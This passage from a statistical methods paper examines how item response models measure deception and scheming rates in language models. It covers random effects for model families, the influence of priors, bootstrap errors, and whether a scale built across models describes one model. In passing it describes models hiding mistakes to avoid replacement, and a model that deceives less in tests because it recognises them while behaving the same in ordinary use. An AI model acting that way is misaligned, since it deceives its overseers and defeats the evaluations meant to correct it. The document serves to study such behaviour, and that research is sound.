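The analyst assumes that each kind of term follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0, fixes one standard deviation to set the unit of the scale, and estimates the others. A model's reported trait value is F + M, its tendency averaged over personas. The standard deviation of S measures how easily prompts change the models' behaviour. The analyst needs R only if a run goes through several scenarios in one context, and should otherwise drop it and enter the data as counts.

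Because every model plays the same ten personas, the analyst should also add a term for each persona's average effect across models. Playing a ruthless trader, for example, probably raises the deception rate of all 12 models.

*A Doubly Latent Space Joint Model for Local Item and Person Dependence* (Jin and Jeon, 2018) describes the usual remedy for related respondents, which is to add a random effect for each group. Educational researchers developed such models for pupils in schools. *A multilevel finite mixture item response model to cluster examinees and schools* (Gnaldi, Bacci and Bartolucci, 2014) applies a two-parameter version to 27,592 Italian students in 1,305 schools. In this version, the school influences a student's ability, and the item parameters are the same in every school.

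That corresponds to F without G. It allows for relatives having similar trait values but not for relatives misreading the same scenario, which is the more serious problem for calibration. Hardy and colleagues' model of agent benchmarks includes a term like H, which allows an AI model to do unexpectedly well or badly on a particular task, and gives every task the same discrimination. *AI Cartography* (2026) has separate effects for a model's architecture, contributor and post-training, but applies them to whole benchmark scores.

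None of these terms helps if the analyst doesn't know which models are related. Jin and Jeon give the example of students who secretly shared answers during a test. Their alternative places respondents and items in an abstract space and uses the answers to estimate the distances between them. Language models could present the same difficulty because developers rarely say whose outputs they trained on.

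### What depends on the prior

The deception study has plenty of data about personas and runs, much less about models, and almost none about families. If each standard deviation is estimated as 1, its approximate 95% interval would be 0.88 to 1.15 for the persona shifts S, 0.68 to 1.9 for the models within families, and 0.57 to 3.7 for the family averages. These intervals don't account for the noise from runs. By the same calculation, the interval for the 1,305 Italian schools would be 0.96 to 1.04.

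The 40 runs per cell let the analyst separate H from run-to-run noise. If each cell had only one run, a model's peculiar response to a scenario under one persona would look the same as chance, which is why *Ask Which, Not How Good* uses three repetitions. Separating G from H is harder because the analyst must decide whether three related models share a peculiarity or have similar ones by accident, and four families provide little evidence for deciding.

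A Bayesian program will give an answer even when the data don't determine one, because the answer then depends on the prior. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a statistical framework from the UK AI Security Institute, includes a worked example with two language models. The example's prior for the standard deviation between models is a half-normal distribution with a scale of 0.1 in log-odds, which puts 95% of its weight below 0.2.

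In the deception example, the models' log-odds have a standard deviation of about 1.1. Under the prior with a scale of 0.1, the most probable estimate of that standard deviation would be about 0.57, even with unlimited runs of all 12 models. With a scale of 1, it would be about 1.05. The narrower prior would roughly halve the standard error for claims about other models, without any new evidence. Luettgau and colleagues recommend checking what a prior implies before fitting the model. With 12 models, the analyst should also refit with several priors and report which conclusions change.

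Hardy and colleagues warn that priors cannot connect parts of a table that have nothing in common. If each family had its own personas, for instance, the answers could not show whether a high deception rate came from the family or the personas, whatever prior the researcher used. The researcher has to prevent this by giving every model the same personas.

Their results also show how a poorly sampled level limits the whole study. The benchmarks on one leaderboard had tested models with only two or three scaffolds each, so adding any number of similar tasks would have raised the reliability of the model rankings by at most 0.097 on a scale from 0 to 1.

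### Resampling models or rows

The bootstrap estimates a standard error without a formula. The computer draws a new data set from the old one at random, with replacement, recalculates the result, and repeats this thousands of times. The standard deviation of the results is the estimate of the standard error, and it depends on the kind of unit the computer draws.

For the 480 runs in one scenario, a bootstrap that resamples individual rows gives a standard error of 0.021. Resampling the 12 models, each with all 40 of its runs, gives about 0.058, slightly below the correct 0.061 because the bootstrap underestimates variation in small samples. Keeping the 12 models fixed and resampling only the runs within each gives 0.019, which is the right standard error for a claim about those models alone.

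*The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) resampled its data at two levels, redrawing either the simulated participants or the trials within each participant. It reports precision separately for each language model. Its standard errors therefore show how much the results would change with more participants simulated by the same model, but not how much they would change with a different model.

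When models are related, the bootstrap should resample whole families. Suppose differences between the four families account for half of the variance between the 12 models. The correct standard error for a wider population is then 0.084. Resampling models gives about 0.056, and resampling families gives about 0.073, which is closer but still too low. Four families can also produce only 35 different resamples. Lin recommends the cluster bootstrap as a check on other methods and advises against relying on it when there are few clusters. With so few families, leaving out one family at a time and recalculating would at least show whether the result depends on a single developer's models.

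Bootstrapping standard errors for item parameters requires refitting the whole item response model to every resample. A resample of 12 models drawn with replacement contains only about eight different models on average, so perfect splits between deceptive and honest models become more common. Many refits will then give discrimination estimates that grow without limit unless a prior restrains them. With a prior, the bootstrap standard error partly reflects that prior.

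## Whether a scale built from many respondents describes one model

Even with a thousand unrelated models, the item parameters would come from comparisons between models. Developers often want to use the scale to describe one model, for example to say that it has a strong tendency to deceive or that the tendency is weaker in its latest version. Psychologists have long debated whether a scale of differences between people can support statements about one person. The same question applies to language models, but researchers can rerun and alter a model in ways they cannot with a person.

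### The argument from psychology

Borsboom and colleagues argue that a trait can explain differences between people without existing as a structure inside any of them. They start from the premise that a standard test measures many people once each, so the fitted trait accounts for how answers vary together across the group. They also assume that a cause must vary with its effect. The fitted model gives each person one fixed trait value, which cannot vary with that person's answers. The trait can therefore explain why groups with different trait values answer differently, but not why one person gave a particular answer.

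Borsboom and colleagues consider the claim that Einstein would have scored lower on an intelligence test if he had been less intelligent. They think it only compares Einstein with some less intelligent person. They contrast intelligence with height, since platform shoes would make Einstein taller and let him reach the same shelves as anyone else of that height. Nobody has shown that lowering one person's intelligence would make his answers match those of a person who already had the lower score.

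The last premise is that a good fit to the group is no evidence about its members. Borsboom and colleagues cite simulations by Molenaar and others in which individuals differed in their number of underlying factors. A statistical model with one or two factors fitted the group's data very well, even when most individuals had some other structure. Two people with the same score may also fail the same question for different reasons. Likewise, two AI models with the same trait value might both hide a mistake, one to avoid being replaced and the other to please its manager.

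Molenaar made the argument more general in *A manifesto on Psychology as idiographic science* (2004). Borsboom and Haslbeck's *Integrating Intra- and Interindividual Phenomena in Psychological Theories* (2024) describes him as arguing that patterns across people match patterns within a person only if each person's behaviour is stationary, with no trend over time, and the same process generates everyone's behaviour. In *The new person-specific paradigm in psychology*, Molenaar and Campbell expect psychological processes to meet such conditions only rarely.

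Borsboom and Haslbeck use typing to show how far a pattern across people can differ from the pattern within one person. People who type faster make fewer errors because they are better typists, but forcing any one of them to type faster produces more errors. Similarly, more capable AI models might deceive less because their developers also spend more on honesty training. In that case, making one model more capable would not necessarily make it more honest.

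### When the inference holds

Inference from the group to the individual is sound if the item curves are the same within each respondent as across respondents, a condition called local homogeneity. Ellis and van den Wollenberg (1993), in *Local homogeneity in latent trait models*, proved that this is equivalent to the item response model holding unchanged in every subpopulation. So if a deception scenario has one curve for Alibaba's models and another for Google's, on a common scale, the curve for all models together cannot hold within every model. Matching curves for the two developers would only weakly support local homogeneity, because the condition must hold in every possible subgroup.

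A researcher can also run one language model many times in each scenario and compare its response rates with the curve. This tests whether the curve gives the right probabilities for that model at its current trait value.

To test whether the model can move along the scale, a researcher has to change its prompt or train it further. A fixed model under one prompt has one trait value, and its answers in separate sessions do not vary together. Borsboom and colleagues call a trait "locally irrelevant" if it differs between individuals but explains no variation within them. If a new prompt raises the model's log-odds of deceiving by 1 in one scenario, it should also raise them by 1 in every other scenario with the same discrimination.

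Defenders of ordinary scales can accept all this and still use them. Borsboom and Haslbeck point out that researchers learned that smoking causes cancer largely by comparing people. In their view, patterns between individuals rule out some theories about what happens within them, even though such patterns do not translate directly to the individual. Weinberger objects more fundamentally that any latent variable that is a cause must be a cause within a subject. Borsboom (2015) replies in *What is causal about individual differences?* that this argument makes clear how strong the assumptions behind such models are.

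A trait can support ranking and prediction even if it doesn't cause a model's behavior. A leaderboard is useful if models with higher trait values usually deceive more, and the short adaptive tests described earlier ranked held-out models well. If a single model's own rates are within a few percentage points of the fitted curve, its developer can ignore the philosophical dispute about causes.

### Three models and two scenarios

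The departures are large in the following case. Three models each face two scenarios, X and Y, and each cell shows the share of runs in which the model deceives.

| | Scenario X | Scenario Y |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Model B | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Model C | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Average | 0.37 | 0.40 |

On average, models deceive slightly less often in X than in Y. This is true of A and B, but C deceives twice as often in X as in Y.

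A and B fit a one-parameter scale almost perfectly. The log-odds of deceiving are higher in Y than in X by 1.35 for A and 1.39 for B, so a researcher who had tested only those two would conclude that X is about 1.37 units more difficult than Y. With A's trait value set at 0, B's is 0.8. The value that best fits C's answers is 2.0, which predicts that C deceives in 44% of runs of X and 76% of runs of Y. The true rates are 80% and 40%, so the scale matches C's average rate of 60% but is badly wrong about both scenarios.

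A two-parameter model can fit better because curves with different slopes can cross. If X has a steep curve and Y a nearly flat one, models low on the scale deceive more in Y, and models high on it deceive more in X. Such curves can match A and C exactly if X discriminates about eight times as well as Y, but they then predict that B deceives in 32% of runs of Y, when the true rate is 50%. No pair of rising curves can fit all three models exactly, because C deceives more than B in X and less than B in Y. Only data from more models could show whether Y's curve is really that flat or just looks flat because C is unusual.

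Crossing curves also mean that a model's position on the scale determines which scenario elicits more deception, so neither scenario is more severe in general.

### Item orders in real data

Wu, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies*, found that the order of items differs between models. They gave 16 models logic puzzles with no incentive to lie. Each puzzle lists who can contact whom and asks whether the first person can reach the last through the others. Half the puzzles have a complete chain, and the rest have one missing link. Chains ranged from 3 to 80 people, with 1,000 questions for each type and length.

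The measure of deceptive intention is the logarithm of the ratio of a model's accuracy on complete chains to its accuracy on broken ones, corrected for a general preference for "yes" or "no". A score far from zero means the model tends to invent links or to overlook them. As the chains grew longer, the score rose for o4-mini and Qwen3-235B but fell for Llama-3.1-8B. For GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini, it rose at first and then fell back towards zero. Longer chains are therefore harsher items for o4-mini but milder ones for Llama-3.1-8B.

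Wu and colleagues also measured how often a model gave the wrong answer about a long broken chain but then the right answer to a shorter question about the same missing link. This rate rose with chain length in all the models, but fell in the weaker ones at the greatest lengths. Wu and colleagues attribute the fall to guessing rather than greater honesty. The high scores may not show deception, because a model that treats long chains as complete but checks short ones properly would score high on both measures without intending to deceive. The results are better evidence that item order varies than that deception varies.

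*Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* reports an extreme case among 1,348 models and 5,761 reasoning questions. On a task with 250 yes-or-no questions, the model BgGPT got all 122 questions with the answer "yes" right and all 128 with the answer "no" wrong. Hebrew-Gemma did exactly the opposite, so a single difficulty for each question describes neither model.

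The method places every model and question on a two-dimensional map and subtracts the distance between a model and a question from the log-odds that the model answers correctly. A question can then be easier for one model than for another with the same overall trait value. In a test on 100 of the models, adding the map reduced the average prediction penalty on withheld answers (the log loss) from 0.354 to 0.332. The version without the map already allowed for each model's strengths by task and correct answer, so this modest gain shows that the remaining differences are partly systematic.

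The same paper also reports that a Phi-3 model and a DeepSeek model differed by only 14 correct answers in total, yet exactly one of them was right on 2,158 questions. A one-trait scale could produce the same figure, so this finding is weaker than it looks. If both models had the same chance of success on each question, either 75% or 25%, exactly one would be right on 37.5% of the questions, or about 2,160.

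The researchers adjusted each model's score to remove the estimated effect of doing better on questions with particular correct answers. This moved the Phi-3 model from 396th place to 814th and the DeepSeek model from 344th to 97th. A model's place on the scale can therefore depend heavily on which of its peculiarities the analyst counts as part of the trait.

### One component across 50 models

Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, found a strong common factor, which might seem to show a single trait. They gave 50 models 45 human questionnaires, reduced each questionnaire to one score per model, and looked for the weighted combination of scores that varied most between models. This first component explained 47.1% of the variance, and the next explained 12.0%. Models that scored high on the first component tended to agree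 more with statements about inner experience and less with socially desirable ones.

The 47.1% refers to questionnaire scores, and the share for individual items would probably be smaller. Because the component comes from a table with one row per model, it shows that models differing on one questionnaire tend to differ on others, but not that a change within one model would move all its scores together.

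Changing the prompt altered the structure. When Plisiecki and colleagues asked the models to answer as a typical human, the variance between models fell by about 61%. They also compared item loadings, which measure how closely answers to an item follow its questionnaire's main factor and play much the same role as discrimination. Items on which the models' disagreement shrank more tended to lose more of their loading. The correlation was weak, at −0.215 across 1,292 items, but a similar relation remained after they allowed for the general drop in variance.

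A third prompt asked the models to answer as themselves, using whatever in their own processing came closest to the human experience in question. The researchers ranked the models on a score closely related to the first component, and the rankings under this prompt and the neutral one correlated at only 0.48. Random variation is unlikely to explain most of the difference, since the models' average answers to 35 repeated items correlated at 0.915 between the two administrations. The loadings are less certain because some come from very few models. For one questionnaire, only two models had answered every item.

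### What the checks can detect

Person-fit statistics measure how surprising a respondent's answers are, given its estimated trait value. The usual one, l_z, takes the logarithm of the probability of the observed answers, subtracts its expected value and divides by its standard deviation. A strongly negative result means the answers fit the item response curves badly.

The five graded scenarios have difficulties from 3 to −1 and discriminations of 1.5. A model that deceives only in the two harshest scenarios gets a trait value of 0.5 and an l_z of 0.8. A model that deceives only in the two mildest gets the same trait value but an l_z of −6.7, so the statistic easily detects a complete reversal. A model that deceives in scenarios 3 and 5 but not in 4 gets an unremarkable l_z of −0.4, so one answer to each of the five scenarios cannot reveal a smaller difference in order.

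More runs make it much easier to detect when a scale doesn't fit a model. If each model in the three-model example is run 40 times per scenario, the scale based on A and B predicts that C will deceive 18 times in X and 30 times in Y. C would actually deceive about 32 times in X and 16 times in Y, and these differences are far too large to attribute to chance.

However, when there are few models, an unusual one can distort the curves used to judge it. Fitting the one-parameter model to A, B and C together shrinks the gap between the scenarios from 1.37 to 0.16 and raises the prediction for C in X to 23 deceptive runs. C then looks less unusual, while A and B fit worse. Leaving out one model at a time and calibrating on the rest reduces this problem when most of the models agree, but with only three models, it in effect treats whichever two agree as the norm.

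Person-fit also misses any change that affects all items alike, because a different trait value explains it perfectly. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used l_z to detect models prompted to be extra cautious on selected safety items, but they needed an earlier trait estimate to detect uniform caution. They set their cut-off at the lowest tenth of 171 models, which would be about one model in a group of 12.

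A researcher can check the order of scenarios separately for each model without fitting a scale. With 40 runs per scenario, C's rates in X and Y differ by 0.4, with a standard error of 0.10. A researcher could usually detect a true gap of about 0.3 with 40 runs per scenario, and a gap of 0.1 with 400. Five scenarios and 12 models give 120 pairs to compare, so a few will appear reversed by chance, and the researcher should require stronger evidence than for a single planned comparison.

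This check can show that a particular model reverses the order, but it provides little information about how common reversals are. If none of 12 unrelated models reverses X and Y, as many as 22% of similar models could still do so, at 95% confidence. A developer whose own model is among the 12 can ignore that figure, because the check tests that model directly.

A third check is to calibrate the same scenarios on personas and on distinct models, and compare the parameters. The two sets of estimates need a common scale first, since the spread of the personas affects the unit. For studies of this kind, Borsboom and Dolan (2007) raise the prior question of what would make factors from different individuals "the same" factor. Matching difficulties and discriminations would be good evidence that the factors are the same.

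The comparison can easily fail, because personas of one model share that model's peculiarities. If each persona shifts its model's log-odds by the same amount in both scenarios, C's personas will make X look 1.8 units harsher than Y, while A's will make it look 1.35 units milder. If a typical model's log-odds depart from the curve by 0.5 in each scenario, as in the earlier example, the gap between two scenarios estimated from one model's personas will typically differ from the gap for models in general by 0.7 units, however many personas the researcher writes. An average over 12 models would be off by about 0.2.

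A mismatch could come from the personas or from the model, and running the same personas on several models would help to separate the two. If the gap between X and Y differs between models, but each model shows the same gap with the personas as without them, the model is the source. If the personas change the gap within each model, the persona prompts have changed how it responds to the scenarios.

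### Three claims about a model

The claim "model C has a high scheming trait" is reasonable as a ranking of the models on these two scenarios. C deceives in 60% of runs on average, compared with 35% for B and 20% for A. Ranking C above A does not depend on the scale, because C deceives more often in both scenarios, but ranking C above B does, because B deceives more often in scenario Y.

The claim has little support as an explanation of C's behaviour. A trait value of 2.0 predicts the wrong rate in both scenarios, and C's high rate in X might come from something specific to X, such as an instruction that C reads differently. "Scheming" also implies that C is pursuing a hidden aim, which a rate of false reports cannot establish. The claim would be stronger if the trait value predicted C's rates in new scenarios and removing the suspected motive lowered them.

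A claim that a scenario is a severe test should specify the model being tested. A developer might pick Y because it is harsher on average, and use it to test a new version of C. An honest result would be reassuring about the new version's behavior in Y, but the developer would have skipped the scenario in which the old version deceived in 80% of runs. A harshness level taken from a rubric carries the same risk, since the annotator has not seen how C responds. The old version's own rates are a better guide to which scenario to use, and running both is safer still.

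The differences between A, B and C do not test whether a new version of one model has moved down the scale, because that is a change within one line of models. Suppose the new version of C deceives in 30% of runs of X and 60% of runs of Y. Its average rate falls from 60% to 45%, and its trait value on the scale built from A and B falls by about 0.7. A report that gave only the trait value would describe an improvement, even though deception in Y rose from 40% to 60%.

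If the model had moved down that scale, its log-odds of deceiving would have fallen by the same amount in both scenarios. Instead, they fell by 2.2 in X and rose by 0.8 in Y. A developer can check whether the changes differ by running both versions 100 times in each scenario, without testing any other model. With that many runs, the increase of 20 percentage points in Y would be nearly three times its standard error.

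Equal falls in deception across both scenarios would support the claim about the scale, but they could also occur because the new version has become better at recognising tests. It may then deceive less in every test scenario but as much as before in ordinary use. The trait value would still fall, and person-fit statistics and the order of the scenarios would look normal.
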